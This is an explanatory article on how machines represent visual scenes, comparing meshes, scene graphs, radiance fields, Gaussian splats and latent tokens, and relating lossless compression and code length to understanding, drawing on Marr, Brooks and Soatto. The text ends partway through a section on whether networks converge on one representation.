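# Visual scene representation, lossless compression and machine understanding

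## Scenes, scene formats and code lengths

A scene representation is a record of a scene's contents that a machine stores and computes with. A household robot needs one to steer round the furniture, and a film studio needs one to place an invented object in a real shot. A photograph of a furnished room might show a sofa, two armchairs, a low table, a lamp, a pile of books, a rug, a shelf, a plant and a curtain. The image file is a grid of coloured dots, and nothing in it marks where the sofa ends and the wall begins. One question is what form a machine should store the scene in. Another is whether a program that can store the exact picture in fewer bits than another program shows a better understanding of the room.

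The question of form is about as old as computer vision. *Thinking in Blender* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to the "Blocks World" of 1963, an early attempt at inverse graphics, which means recovering from an image the scene description that a renderer, a program that draws pictures from such descriptions, would need to produce it. The question about bits comes from information theory, the mathematics of codes that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

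Engineers have since developed many scene formats, which are human-designed forms of scene representation. *Recent Advances and Trends in Learning-based 3D Representations* (Schockaert, Laga and colleagues, 2026) defines a 3D representation as a function that takes a query and returns properties, which helps show how the formats differ. With a mesh, the query is a face number and a place on that face, and the function returns a position in space. With a radiance field, the query is a position and a viewing direction, and the function returns a colour and a density. Each format makes some queries easy to compute and does not support others.

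### Meshes, object lists, scene graphs and scene programs

A mesh records surfaces as a list of vertices, which are points with three coordinates, and a list of faces, which are usually triangles joining three of those vertices. The triangles can differ in size, so a bare wall may need only two while the folds of the curtain need thousands. An image wrapped over the surface, called a texture, supplies the colour. Graphics chips draw triangles very fast and physics engines accept them directly, so a program can easily compute whether the lamp is visible from the door or whether a ball would bounce off the table.

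A mesh describes only the boundary of a shape. Kahl, Hebel and Arens (2025) point out in *Efficient representation of 3D spatial data for defense-related applications* that a mesh can separate inside from outside but cannot hold properties that vary smoothly through a volume, such as smoke or temperature. They add that building a correct mesh from noisy, incomplete sensor data is hard. A bare mesh also has no object labels, so if a scanner produced one continuous surface for the whole room, nothing marks where the sofa's triangles end and the rug's begin.

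An object list represents a scene as a table with one row per named object. Each row gives the object's class ("armchair"), position, orientation and size. *Procedural Scene Programs for Open-Universe Scene Generation* (2025) describes a 3D scene in much this way, as a collection of objects with size, mesh, position and orientation. A program can count the armchairs by counting their rows, and find the distance from the lamp to the sofa by subtracting their positions. The table has no columns for the rug's pattern, a dent in a cushion or the direction of the light, so it omits them. Nothing in the format prevents furniture from overlapping or floating, and the same paper reports that language models tend to make these errors when they write room layouts.

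A scene graph adds relations between the objects. Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues (2026), in *3D Scene Graphs*, a survey whose companion catalogue lists more than 150 papers, define it as a tuple:

$$\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{V}_g, \mathcal{V}_f, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{E}_f, [\mathcal{L}])$$

𝒱 is the set of nodes and ℰ the set of directed edges between them. The function 𝒱_g assigns each node the part of the 3D map it occupies, while 𝒱_f and ℰ_f attach attributes to nodes and edges. The optional function ℒ sorts the nodes into layers, such as building, rooms, places and objects. In the photographed room, the lamp is a node with a class and a bounding box (the smallest box that encloses it), and an edge labelled "on top of" runs from the lamp to the table. Any part of the tuple may vary with time, such as an attribute giving the opening angle of a door.

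The objects layer in *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs* (2025) stores a label, a position and a bounding box for each object, which amounts to an object list with edges added. Some of those edges are redundant, since the boxes already determine which objects are next to each other. Others add information that the boxes don't imply, such as which switch controls a lamp. Rotondi and colleagues find that designers usually hard-code the layers, and that most systems keep a single estimate of the world even though their views are partial. A graph built from the one photograph would therefore record a guess about what is behind the sofa in the same way as it records the sofa itself.

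A scene program is code, often a script for the 3D software Blender, that builds the scene when run. One line can place two armchairs mirrored about a table, and changing one number then moves both. *TelePhysica* (2026) lists the advantages as an interpretable hierarchy, separable objects and editing by parameters. *SceneCode* (2026) also calls programs compact and editable, but finds that most earlier systems handled single objects or visual layout and gave little support for physical interaction, such as opening a drawer.

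Writing such a program from a photograph requires solving the full inverse graphics problem. He and colleagues used a general vision-language model, Claude Opus 4.7, with no extra training. The model first breaks the photograph down into a scene graph whose smallest parts are simple shapes such as spheres, cubes and cones, then writes a rough Blender scene from the graph. It does this four times, with a new graph each time, and a selector keeps the most complete scene. The model then refines geometry, materials, composition and lighting, in that order. At each stage, a second copy of the model renders the scene, compares it with the photograph and returns a checklist of faults. This repeats for at most five rounds on geometry, three each on materials and composition, and two on lighting. Working in stages produced markedly more faithful scenes than asking for everything at once. The resulting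 script can render the scene from new viewpoints, under new lighting or with the furniture rearranged. The render resembles the photograph but does not match it exactly, because it lacks any detail that the script's shapes and materials cannot express.

### Radiance fields, Gaussian splats and latent representations

A radiance field drops objects and surfaces altogether. It assigns to every point in space a density σ and, for each direction from which one might look, a colour **c**. In the neural radiance field, or NeRF, which Mildenhall and colleagues introduced in 2020, a small neural network stores the whole field: five numbers go in (three for position, two for direction) and four come out (red, green, blue and density). To draw one pixel, the renderer follows a ray **r**(t) = **o** + t**d** from the camera at **o** in direction **d**, and adds up the light between a near distance t_n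 and a far distance t_f:

$$C(\mathbf{r})=\int_{t_n}^{t_f} T(t)\,\sigma(\mathbf{r}(t))\,\mathbf{c}(\mathbf{r}(t),\mathbf{d})\,dt, \qquad T(t)=\exp\left(-\int_{t_n}^{t}\sigma(\mathbf{r}(s))\,ds\right)$$

The transmittance T(t) is the probability that the ray travels from t_n to t without hitting anything. A point therefore contributes to the pixel if it is dense and nothing dense lies in front of it. In practice the computer replaces the integral with a sum over samples along the ray, where a sample of density σ and spacing δ has opacity 1 − exp(−σδ). If the ray crosses the thin curtain, with opacity 0.3, and then meets the wall, with opacity 1, the pixel gets 0.3 of the curtain's colour and 0.7 of the wall's.

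Every step of this sum is differentiable, so an optimiser can compare the drawn pixel with the photographed one and adjust the network's weights to shrink the difference. The original method needs tens of photographs, up to about a hundred, with known camera positions, but it is very good at novel view synthesis, which means producing an image of a scene from a new viewpoint.

A radiance field lacks nearly everything an object list has. It represents a sofa only as a region of higher density. It also stores lighting as part of the colour, so there is no way to switch off a lamp in the scene. In *NeRFs*, a history of the method by one of its inventors, Ramamoorthi explains that the field treats the scene as if it emitted light, with the illumination "baked in", and calls this a mathematical convenience. The shapes may also be wrong, because training rewards only the match with photographs.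 Patches of fog or floating specks can look right from the training angles, a problem that Schockaert and colleagues call shape-radiance ambiguity. *A Comparative Evaluation of Geometric Accuracy in NeRF and Gaussian Splatting* (2026) criticises roboticists for often judging such models by the quality or speed of the rendering, although a robot arm depends on where the surface is.

Gaussian splatting, which Kerbl and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the idea of fitting a coloured volume to photographs but replaces the network with a large set of soft ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid has a centre μ, an opacity, a colour that may change with viewing direction, and a covariance matrix Σ that fixes its shape. Its influence at a point p falls off as

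$$g(p)=\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(p-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(p-\mu)\right), \qquad \Sigma = R\,S\,S^{\top}R^{\top}$$

where S stretches the ellipsoid along its axes and R rotates it. Writing Σ as this product keeps the matrix valid while the optimiser changes its parts. To draw an image, the renderer projects the ellipsoids onto the picture plane, divides the plane into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, sorts the ellipsoids in each tile by depth and blends them with the arithmetic of the curtain and the wall. No network runs for each sample, which is why splats render in real time. During training the optimiser clones small ellipsoids where detail is missing, splits large ones and deletes those that contribute nothing.

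An editor can move or delete individual splats, which is awkward to do with a network's weights. But splats still represent geometry poorly. Kahl and colleagues show a splat model of a road that looks convincing from the training cameras but partly transparent from a direction no photograph covered.

The remaining option is to let a network form its own record, called a latent representation. This is a set of numbers inside the trained network, with meanings that no designer assigned. In *SceneTok*, Asim, Wewer and Lenssen (2026) trained an encoder that turns a set of views of a room into an unordered set of tokens, each a short list of numbers, and a decoder that draws the room from any requested camera position. Training required only that the decoder produce the right views from the tokens.

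Latent representations can exploit overlap between photographs. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Any 3D Scene is Worth 1K Tokens*, observe that 32 images of 256 by 256 pixels make 8,192 tokens when each is cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, while the scene itself may need only about 1,024, because many of the images show the same parts of it. Their encoder therefore produces a fixed number of tokens regardless of the number of views. The boundary between latent representations and designed formats is not sharp. *SceneAE* (2026), for example, ties each latent to an explicit position in space but leaves its contents to training. When given nine frames and asked for twenty other viewpoints, it outperformed a splat model and two purely latent models, including *SceneTok*, on two standard collections of scenes. *SceneAE* attributes this result to the explicit positions, which show the decoder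 directly where each latent should appear in the new picture.

Latents simplify the task they were trained for, which here is rendering views. Finding the number of armchairs from them requires further processing. Researchers disagree about whether a network that learns such codes still has any use for human-designed formats.

### How the formats compare, and what they cost in bits

Recent surveys do not name a single best format. Kahl and colleagues rate formats with stars, which they describe as estimates. For surface accuracy, meshes get four stars, and neural fields and splats get two each. For visual fidelity, meshes get two and the others get four each. For computing things such as visibility, routes and collisions, meshes get four and the others get one each. *A Cookbook of 3D Vision* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) rates the efficiency of splats "very high" and that of meshes "medium".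 These ratings do not necessarily conflict, because the *Cookbook* lists real-time rendering as the application of splats, and a format can be quick to draw but slow to use in a physics simulation.

The sources disagree more about memory. Kahl and colleagues give splats the top rating, while Schockaert and colleagues list excessive memory use, caused by millions of ellipsoids, among the original method's main limitations. Memory use depends largely on the number of ellipsoids allowed. In *C3G*, An, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a network to describe a scene with about 2,000 ellipsoids, some 65 times fewer than methods that assign at least one to every pixel, and still obtained competitive images. Meshes remain dominant in engineering, which Schockaert and colleagues attribute to the unsolved problem of getting realistic looks, accurate geometry and speed from one representation.

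The formats also differ in size by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the photograph measures 256 by 256 pixels, with red, green and blue values of 8 bits each. The raw file takes 256 × 256 × 24 = 1,572,864 bits. An object list uses 10 bits per object to pick one of 1,024 classes, six 16-bit numbers for the pose (three for position, three for rotation) and three more for the size. This adds up to 154 bits per object, or 1,540 for the ten objects in the room. A mesh with 10,000 vertices and 20,000 triangles takes 960,000 bits for the vertices, at three 32-bit coordinates each, and 840,000 for the triangles. Each triangle is stored as three vertex indices of 14 bits, which is enough to identify one of 10,000 vertices.

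| Record | What the count includes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Object list | 10 objects at 154 bits | 1,540 |
| Gaussian splats | 2,000 ellipsoids of one colour each, 14 numbers of 32 bits | 896,000 |
| Latent tokens, as in SceneTok | 32,760 numbers of 32 bits | about 1,050,000 |
| Raw photograph | 65,536 pixels at 24 bits | 1,572,864 |
| Mesh without texture | 10,000 vertices, 20,000 triangles | about 1,800,000 |
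| Original NeRF | 5 megabytes of network weights | about 40,000,000 |

The object list is about a thousand times shorter than the photograph, but this ratio does not measure compression because the descriptions hold different information. The list has too little detail for anyone to redraw the rug, while the mesh, the splats and the NeRF may all include the back of the sofa, which the photograph does not show. The list's length also excludes the catalogue needed to read it. Ten bits can identify an armchair only to a reader who already has the 1,024 classes and knows what armchairs look like. The pose numbers are also more precise than the photograph can justify. Sixteen bits divide a room 6.5 metres long into steps of a tenth of a millimetre, and nobody could place a sofa nearly that precisely from one small photograph.

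Comparing sizes is fairer when the systems do the same task. Asim and colleagues gave several systems twelve views of each scene from RealEstate10K, a collection of property videos, and had them render other views. Two splat-based systems stored 46.4 million numbers per scene, a purely latent one called LVSM stored 1.57 million, and *SceneTok* stored 32,760. *SceneTok* also had the best score on pixel error, 23.99 decibels against 21.55 for the better of the two splat systems, though that splat system scored slightly higher on structural similarity. A much shorter record can therefore serve this purpose as well or better, but part of the saving comes from the decoder, which makes up fine detail that the tokens have lost, such as the spines of books on a table.

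### Lossless codes and prediction

In lossy coding, the decoder can invent plausible spines because it only has to return something close to the original, as with JPEG photographs. Lossless compression, used in PNG images and ZIP archives, encodes data in fewer bits so that the decoder can recover every original bit. The claim that shorter codes show better understanding concerns lossless codes. A scene description can only be one part of such a code, which must also include the residual, the correction that turns the description's prediction into the exact picture.

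No lossless code can shorten every file. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 strings shorter than n bits, so two files would have to share a code and the decoder could not tell them apart. A code that shortens some files must lengthen others. This matters little in practice, because almost all possible 256 by 256 images look like television static, and those can be the ones that get longer. Designing a good code requires deciding in advance which images are likely.

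An outcome's probability determines its ideal code length. Suppose that each outcome has its own codeword of 0s and 1s, and that no codeword is the beginning of another, so the decoder can always tell where one stops. Using "0" as a codeword then rules out every other string that starts with 0, which is half of all strings. In general, a codeword of L bits uses up a share 2^(−L) of the available strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. The average length is smallest when each outcome's share equals its probability p, so 2^(−L) = p and L = −log₂ p. An outcome with probability 1/2 needs a codeword of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 needs 10 bits.

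A crude version of the photograph might represent each patch with one of four symbols: wall, floor, sofa or lamp. Suppose their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The ideal code lengths are then 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have exactly these lengths. The average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per patch. A code with no model of the probabilities treats all four symbols as equally likely and uses 2 bits per patch. A code that has the odds backwards, with 1/8 each for wall and floor, 1/4 for sofa and 1/2 for lamp, does worse than having no model, averaging 2.625 bits per patch.

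Separate codewords match the ideal lengths here only because every probability is a power of one half. A symbol with probability 0.99 has an ideal length of 0.0145 bits, but a codeword cannot be shorter than one bit. A thousand such symbols would therefore take 1,000 bits instead of 14.5. Arithmetic coding removes this waste by giving one codeword to the whole message.

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probabilities: wall gets 0 to 0.5, floor 0.5 to 0.75, sofa 0.75 to 0.875 and lamp the rest. It keeps the part that belongs to the first symbol, divides that part in the same proportions, and so on. For the message "wall, wall, floor, lamp" the interval shrinks as follows:

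| Symbol | Interval after it | Width |
|---|---|---|
| wall | 0 to 0.5 | 1/2 |
| wall | 0 to 0.25 | 1/4 |
| floor | 0.125 to 0.1875 | 1/16 |
| lamp | 0.1796875 to 0.1875 | 1/128 |

The final width is the product of the four probabilities. The encoder then sends enough binary digits to single out this interval. Here seven digits do it, 0010111, because the numbers that begin 0.0010111 in binary are exactly those in the last row. Seven bits is also the ideal cost, since −log₂(1/128) = 7. In less tidy cases the interval does not line up with the binary grid, and the encoder may have to send a little more. If the whole message has probability P, a string of −log₂ P bits, rounded up, plus one is always enough to land inside the interval. The overhead therefore stays below two bits for the entire message, whether it has four symbols or four million. (The decoder also has to know where the message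 ends, and real computers add a tiny cost by rounding.)

The probabilities need not stay fixed. Before each symbol the encoder can ask a model for fresh probabilities in light of everything so far, and the decoder, which has already recovered the same earlier symbols and runs the same model, gets the same numbers. By the chain rule of probability, the cost of the message is then the sum of the costs of its steps:

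$$-\log_2 P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

This sum is the code length, the number of bits a lossless code uses to store the data. Any program that assigns probabilities to the next symbol can therefore be turned into a lossless compressor, and the more probability it gives to the symbols that actually occur, the smaller the compressed file. The conversion also works in reverse, because a code that uses L bits for an outcome behaves like a predictor that gave it probability 2^(−L).

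For the real photograph, the symbols are the 196,608 colour values. A model that gives each of the 256 levels the same probability needs 8 bits per value, the same as the raw file. After the left half of a smooth wall, a model can assign high probability to more of the same shade. If the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the correct values is 1/16, it needs 4 bits per value, which halves the file size. These figures assume that the decoder already has the model. Counting the model's length as well leads to two-part codes and to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs given data exactly.

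Researchers usually report the average rather than the total. Log-perplexity is the average code length per token that a model achieves on unseen data, where a token is now the discrete unit that the model predicts, such as a piece of a word or one colour value:

$$\text{log-perplexity}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Machine-learning papers also call log-perplexity cross-entropy loss, and many compute it with natural logarithms, in which case one unit equals about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the log-perplexity in bits. The four-patch message has a log-perplexity of 7/4 = 1.75 bits and a perplexity of about 3.4, as if the model had been choosing among 3.4 equally likely symbols at each step instead of four. If two models cut their data into different tokens, their log-perplexities can't be compared until they are converted to a common unit, such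 as bits per pixel. It is equally important that the data be unseen, because a model that had memorised this photograph could give it a probability close to 1 and store it in a couple of bits without being any better at compressing photographs of other rooms.

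## Whether one scene representation can be the canonical one

Roboticists sometimes write as if one form of scene representation were the correct one. The doctoral thesis *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (Fang, 2024), for example, asks how to build "the right scene representation" for a robot and, separately, the right representation of its task. A canonical representation would be right for every system and every purpose. "Right" could mean any of four things, and a form can be right in one sense but not the others. It might be true to the physical scene (fidelity). It might give every scene exactly one description, so that two machines looking at the same room would produce the same one (uniqueness). It might contain enough information for every task (sufficiency). Or it might be the form that all capable systems arrive at, wherever they start (convergence).

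Accuracy rules out mistakes, such as a sofa in the wrong corner, but it leaves too many candidates for a canonical representation. A mesh of the low table and a data row giving its size and position can both be accurate. Soatto and Chiuso (2014) point out in *Visual Representations*, a theory of what a seeing system should store, that an image has finitely many dimensions while the scene behind it generally has infinitely many. Any stored record therefore omits something, and accuracy alone doesn't determine what to omit.

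A convention can often make a scene's representation unique within a format. A square table looks the same after a quarter turn, so an object list could correctly give any of four angles for its orientation, and a rule such as "write the smallest angle" leaves only one. Another rule could specify how a mesh divides a flat wall into triangles. Since each format can have its own rules, uniqueness is not a reason to prefer one format over another.

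### Marr's stages from image to object

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr gave the most influential account of what a seeing system should record. He defined a representation as "a formal system for making explicit certain entities or types of information", together with rules for applying it, and he called the result of applying it to a particular thing a description. In his terms, the object list format is a representation, and the ten completed rows for the photographed room are a description.

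Marr's main example was numerals. The number thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals (3 × 10 + 7), 100101 in binary (32 + 4 + 1) and XXXVII in Roman numerals. All three identify the number exactly. Arabic numerals make it easy to see that 1,000 is a power of ten, while binary makes it easy to see that 1,024 is a power of two, because it is written as a 1 followed by ten zeros. Multiplication is easy in Arabic or binary numerals and very awkward in Roman ones. Marr concluded that any representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover.

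The example also shows that "canonical" has more than one meaning. Arabic and binary numerals both describe every whole number correctly, and each system gives it exactly one standard numeral, but neither is the right system for all arithmetic. Marr did not expect one representation to serve all of vision either, and wrote that "it is inconceivable that all seeing animals use the same representations". His favourite example was the housefly, whose flight control Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio had analysed. If the fly's visual field expands fast enough, the fly lands. If a small patch moves against its background, the fly steers using the patch's angle and angular velocity. Because this steering is tuned for chasing another fly a few inches away, the fly will also waste energy chasing a falling leaf or a distant elephant. Marr guessed that such signals make up about 60% of fly vision,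 and he thought it very unlikely that a fly explicitly represents surfaces.

Marr proposed something much richer for people. A 1973 lecture by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington had convinced him that human vision can work out an object's shape without identifying the object. Her patients with damage to the right parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, could recognise a pail from the side but denied that the same pail seen from above was a pail. Patients with damage on the left had often lost their language but could still show that they understood an object's shape, even from an unusual angle. Marr therefore treated working out shape as the main task of vision and divided that task into stages.

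| Stage | What it makes explicit | Centred on |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Brightness at each point | Viewer |
| Primal sketch | Edges, blobs, line endings and their groupings | Viewer |
| 2.5D sketch | Orientation and rough distance of each visible patch of surface, and the places where these jump | Viewer |
| 3D model | An object's parts, as a hierarchy of axes with simple volumes attached | Object |

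The primal sketch of the lamp in the photographed room would contain a line where the brightness changes, but it would not show whether the shade ends there or a shadow falls across it. The 2.5D sketch would add that the surface on one side of the line is nearer and curves away. It covers only the visible fronts of things, which is why it is called 2.5D, and it changes whenever the viewer moves. The 3D model would describe the lamp along its own upright axis, as a thin cylinder with a wide cone on top, and this description would hold from any side.

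Marr put surfaces before objects in this scheme because he saw no way to define objects from an image. He thought a nose, a head or a man on horseback could each be an object or part of a larger one, depending on how one chose to think of it, whereas the distance and slant of a surface are definite physical quantities.

At the last stage, the description must be canonical. To recognise the lamp, a system must compare a new description with a stored one, so the same shape must produce the same description each time. Marr's counterexample is a description that builds a shape out of small cubes. If the whole grid shifts by half a cube, the description can change considerably even though the shape has not. Cubes a foot wide would largely avoid this problem, but they would represent a person as a stack of about six cubes. Marr wanted a coordinate frame determined by the shape itself, such as the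 long axis of a sausage. He restricted his 3D model to shapes with clear axes of elongation or symmetry, which include most animals. The four plausible axes of a door are manageable, but a crumpled newspaper has a great many possible axes, all of them poor.

Marr also admitted that experimenters had hardly tested the 2.5D sketch and that nobody knew whether it existed in the sense he proposed. He thus proposed his canonical description only for one purpose, recognition, in one kind of animal, and for shapes that suit it.

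### Robots and people without a complete record

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks rejected the idea that an intelligent system needs a central description of its surroundings. Robots of the time usually built a model of the room, used it to plan, and then moved. Brooks instead built robots from parallel layers, each connecting sensors directly to motors. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. These robots operated unsupervised in ordinary offices. He advised using the world as its own model, which means sensing a fact again when it matters instead of storing it.

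Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, shows how far this can go. It collected empty drinks cans, but no part of its program signalled to the arm that the robot had reached one. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and extended the arm when they stopped turning, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers.

These results suggest that a system does not need one central record that all its parts use. Even a layer that only avoids obstacles has to hold a distance reading long enough to act on it, so the results do not show that a robot can do without records. Such a reading is a very small scene representation suited to one job, like the fly's two numbers. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist who replied to Brooks in the same year, accepted that much behaviour needs no concepts but argued that the approach would not be enough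 for tasks that depend on events beyond the reach of the senses or on predicting other agents. Herbert, for example, could not have remembered a can in another room and gone to fetch it. A different reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, objected to Brooks's insistence on physical robots and proposed software environments such as operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper.

Kevin O'Regan, a psychologist in Paris, made a similar claim about people in 1992. The human eye sees fine detail only in a small central region and jumps to a new place about three times a second. O'Regan argued that the brain does not join these glimpses into one detailed picture, though psychologists had long wondered how it did so. He proposed that people use the world as an outside memory, which they consult by moving their eyes, and that they have the impression of seeing a whole room in detail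 because they can look at any part of it at will.

Experiments on change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in a scene, seemed to support him. Ronald Rensink, O'Regan and James Clark (1997) showed people a photograph for about a quarter of a second, then a blank screen for 80 milliseconds, then an altered photograph, then another blank, and repeated the cycle until the viewer found the change. Viewers needed about 17 alternations on average, or nearly 11 seconds, to find changes to things of marginal interest, and about seven alternations for things of central interest. Without the blanks, they found the changes almost at once. Someone who held a complete, picture-like record of the first photograph should have been able to compare it with the second.

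But missing a change may only mean that the viewer never compared the scene before and after. In a study by Daniel Simons and colleagues (2002), an experimenter holding a basketball asked pedestrians for directions, and a confederate removed the ball during the conversation. Many pedestrians reported no change, yet some could describe the ball's unusual colours when asked about it directly. Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson (2002) found that people could detect that an object in a scene had been replaced after they had looked at it and then looked elsewhere. The evidence therefore weighs against a complete internal picture but fits well with a partial record of what a person has attended to. The scene also can't serve as an outside memory once it is out of reach, as when someone tries to recall where they left their keys.

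### How the best record changes with the task

The fly, the can-collecting robot and the person looking for keys each need different facts. Soatto and Chiuso turned this into a definition. Let x be the images a system has received, θ the answer to some question about the scene, and φ(x) the record that the system keeps. The record is sufficient for the question if it supports the same conclusions as the images do:

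$$p(\theta \mid \phi(x)) = p(\theta \mid x)$$

Soatto and Chiuso define the best representation as a minimal sufficient statistic for a task that is also invariant to nuisances. A statistic is any quantity φ(x) computed from the data x, which here is an image. It is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the image that is relevant to the task. It is minimal if it can also be computed from every other sufficient statistic, so that it contains nothing superfluous. Nuisances are factors, such as lighting, that affect the image but not the answer. The statistic is invariant if φ(gx) = φ(x) for any change g in a nuisance.

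Suppose the handle of a cup on the low table can point in eight directions, its label reads "tea", "milk", "soup" or "ink", and the light has four levels. The three properties are independent, the values of each are equally likely, and the camera can always make out all three. There are then 8 × 4 × 4 = 128 possible images, and it takes 7 bits to say which one occurred.

| Task | Minimal sufficient record | Bits |
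|---|---|---|
| Grasp the cup by its handle | Handle direction | 3 |
| Read the label | Word | 2 |
| Do both | Direction and word | 5 |
| Answer any question about the image | The image itself | 7 |

The word is a nuisance for the robot that grasps, as the direction of the handle is for the robot that reads. Neither robot can work out its answer from the other's record. The definition therefore gives a best record for each task but no best record overall.

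The theory also leaves the form of the record open. A handle direction of 90 degrees, the number 2 in a list of eight directions and the word "east" are equally minimal and sufficient, because a program can convert any of them into the others. Given a task, the theory determines which facts to keep, but it doesn't answer Marr's question of which of those facts to make easy to use.

The ideal record is hard to compute for real scenes. One mathematical candidate lists, for each possible scene, how well it explains the image under the most favourable setting of the nuisances. This list is generally infinite. Soatto and Chiuso show how to approximate it by trying a finite sample of settings, and argue that standard image descriptors and convolutional networks do something close to this under very restrictive assumptions. *Visual Scene Representations* (Soatto, Dong and Karianakis, 2014) derives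 expressions for data in which objects change size or hide one another.

In the last row of the table, nobody knows the task in advance. If any question about the image may come up, no two of the 128 images can share a record, because the record would not show which of them occurred. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) calls the image itself the trivial sufficient statistic. Any lossless code for the image is also sufficient, including the shortest program that outputs it. A representation that is sufficient for every task must therefore preserve everything in the image, which does not make the sofa or the cup explicit. A designer can do better only by guessing which tasks are likely, and a removal company would guess differently from an insurer who wants to value the books.

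The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the data instead of the task. It assumes that real data occupy a small, low-dimensional part of the space of possible data. Pictures of rooms, for instance, can vary in only so many ways. A learning system should find this structure by compression and turn it into a "compact and structured representation", which the book describes as a form of memory. This memory can then serve many tasks, such as completing a damaged image or estimating motion.

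The best support for this view comes from physical action. Grasping the cup, walking round the table and tidying the books are different tasks, but all require knowing which things move together, where they are and how much space they take up. A robot that stored only pixels would have to work these facts out again each time. This is consistent with Soatto and Chiuso's definition, because physical interaction is a large class of tasks that all need some of the same information. But that information would be a shared minimum for machines with bodies like ours, and it would still omit the label on the cup.

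### Fog, a waterfall, a mirror, leaves and a cushion

To record what is where, we have to assume that the scene consists of things with locations. This is mostly true of furnished rooms, but not of some ordinary scenes.

Fog has no surface, so any mesh of it has an arbitrary boundary. An object list could include a row for "fog" with a box around the whole valley, which would be accurate but nearly useless to a driver. A radiance field does much better because it stores density. With a density of 0.1 per metre, a wall ten metres away still supplies exp(−0.1 × 10), or about 37%, of the light in its pixel. But a field with baked-in lighting cannot show what happens when a car turns on its headlights, because that requires a record of how the droplets scatter light.

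A waterfall keeps its shape while its water is constantly replaced. One could store a new mesh for every frame of a film, but each would be accurate for only a fraction of a second. An object list needs a single row for the waterfall, and that row never changes. Photographs taken at different times show the spray in different places, so a static radiance field fitted to them will tend to blur it. Predicting where a floating stick would go requires the speed and direction of the flow, which none of these records contains. Marr described a river in layers: flat water, rocks that disturb it, ripples that follow the wind and weeds that follow the current. Each layer has its own scale, and a person may care about any of them.

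When a room has a mirror on the wall, a representation can reproduce photographs of the room and still get its physical layout wrong. The mirror is a flat sheet, which an object list or a mesh can describe in a few numbers if the renderer can simulate reflections. A radiance field trained only to reproduce photographs often does so by placing a second room behind the wall. Human stereo vision also places a reflected lamp behind the wall. A robot that planned a path through this second room would hit the glass, but someone straightening a collar needs the reflected scene.

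At the earlier example's 154 bits per object, a heap of 2,000 leaves would take 308,000 bits, and most of the rows would be guesses because most of the leaves are out of sight. "Heap, one metre wide" is enough for a gardener with a rake, but someone looking for a ring in the heap needs to know about individual leaves. Marr raised the same difficulty with a field of ripe wheat, which is many separate stems from nearby and a single surface from far away. He also printed a photograph of just two overlapping leaves in which part of the edge between them could not be detected from the brightness values.

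A loose sofa cushion and a sewn-on one can look identical in a photograph, so whoever writes the object list has to guess between ten rows and eleven. A better list could store a probability, such as 0.7 for "loose", and a robot could then check by pulling on the cushion. But even if the cushion is loose, no measurement can determine whether to list it separately. A buyer counts the sofa and its loose cushions as one thing, while a person doing the laundry counts the cushions separately.

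In each of these scenes, several records can be true at once, and the useful one depends on what someone intends to do. With the mirror and the cushion, the images alone may also not determine the facts. A system can hold several records and switch between them, roughly as Marr's stages do, but it would then have a collection of forms instead of a canonical one.

### Whether capable networks converge on one form

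If networks with different designs and training data all ended up with the same internal record, that record would have a claim to be canonical despite these arguments, even if nobody could have derived it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things people perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

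They gave three reasons to expect it. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks narrows the choice. Larger networks can get closer to the best available representation. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and there are fewer of these than complicated ones. The second reason assumes that a single best representation exists, which is a large part of what is in dispute.

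They also proved convergence for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. The ideal network gives each observation a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that the inner product of two embeddings (multiply matching entries and add up the results) equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

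$$K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}$$

If a cushion appears in 5% of all moments but in 40% of the moments near a sofa, the pointwise mutual information of the two is log₂(0.40/0.05) = 3. If every event corresponded to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, pictures and sentences would have the same probabilities as the events behind them, and a network trained on either would end up with the same inner products. Real captions break this assumption, since "a sofa in a living room" fits many different photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that agreement might be limited by how much information the two sources share.

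To measure convergence in real networks, they used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model embeds the pictures and a language model embeds the captions. For each item i, one finds its k nearest neighbours among the pictures, N_k^a(i), and among the captions, N_k^b(i), and counts the overlap:

$$s_i=\frac{\left|N_k^{a}(i)\cap N_k^{b}(i)\right|}{k}$$

The score is the average over all items. It is 1 if the two models always agree on the neighbours and close to 0 if they agree only by chance (about 0.01 with k = 10 and 1,024 pairs).

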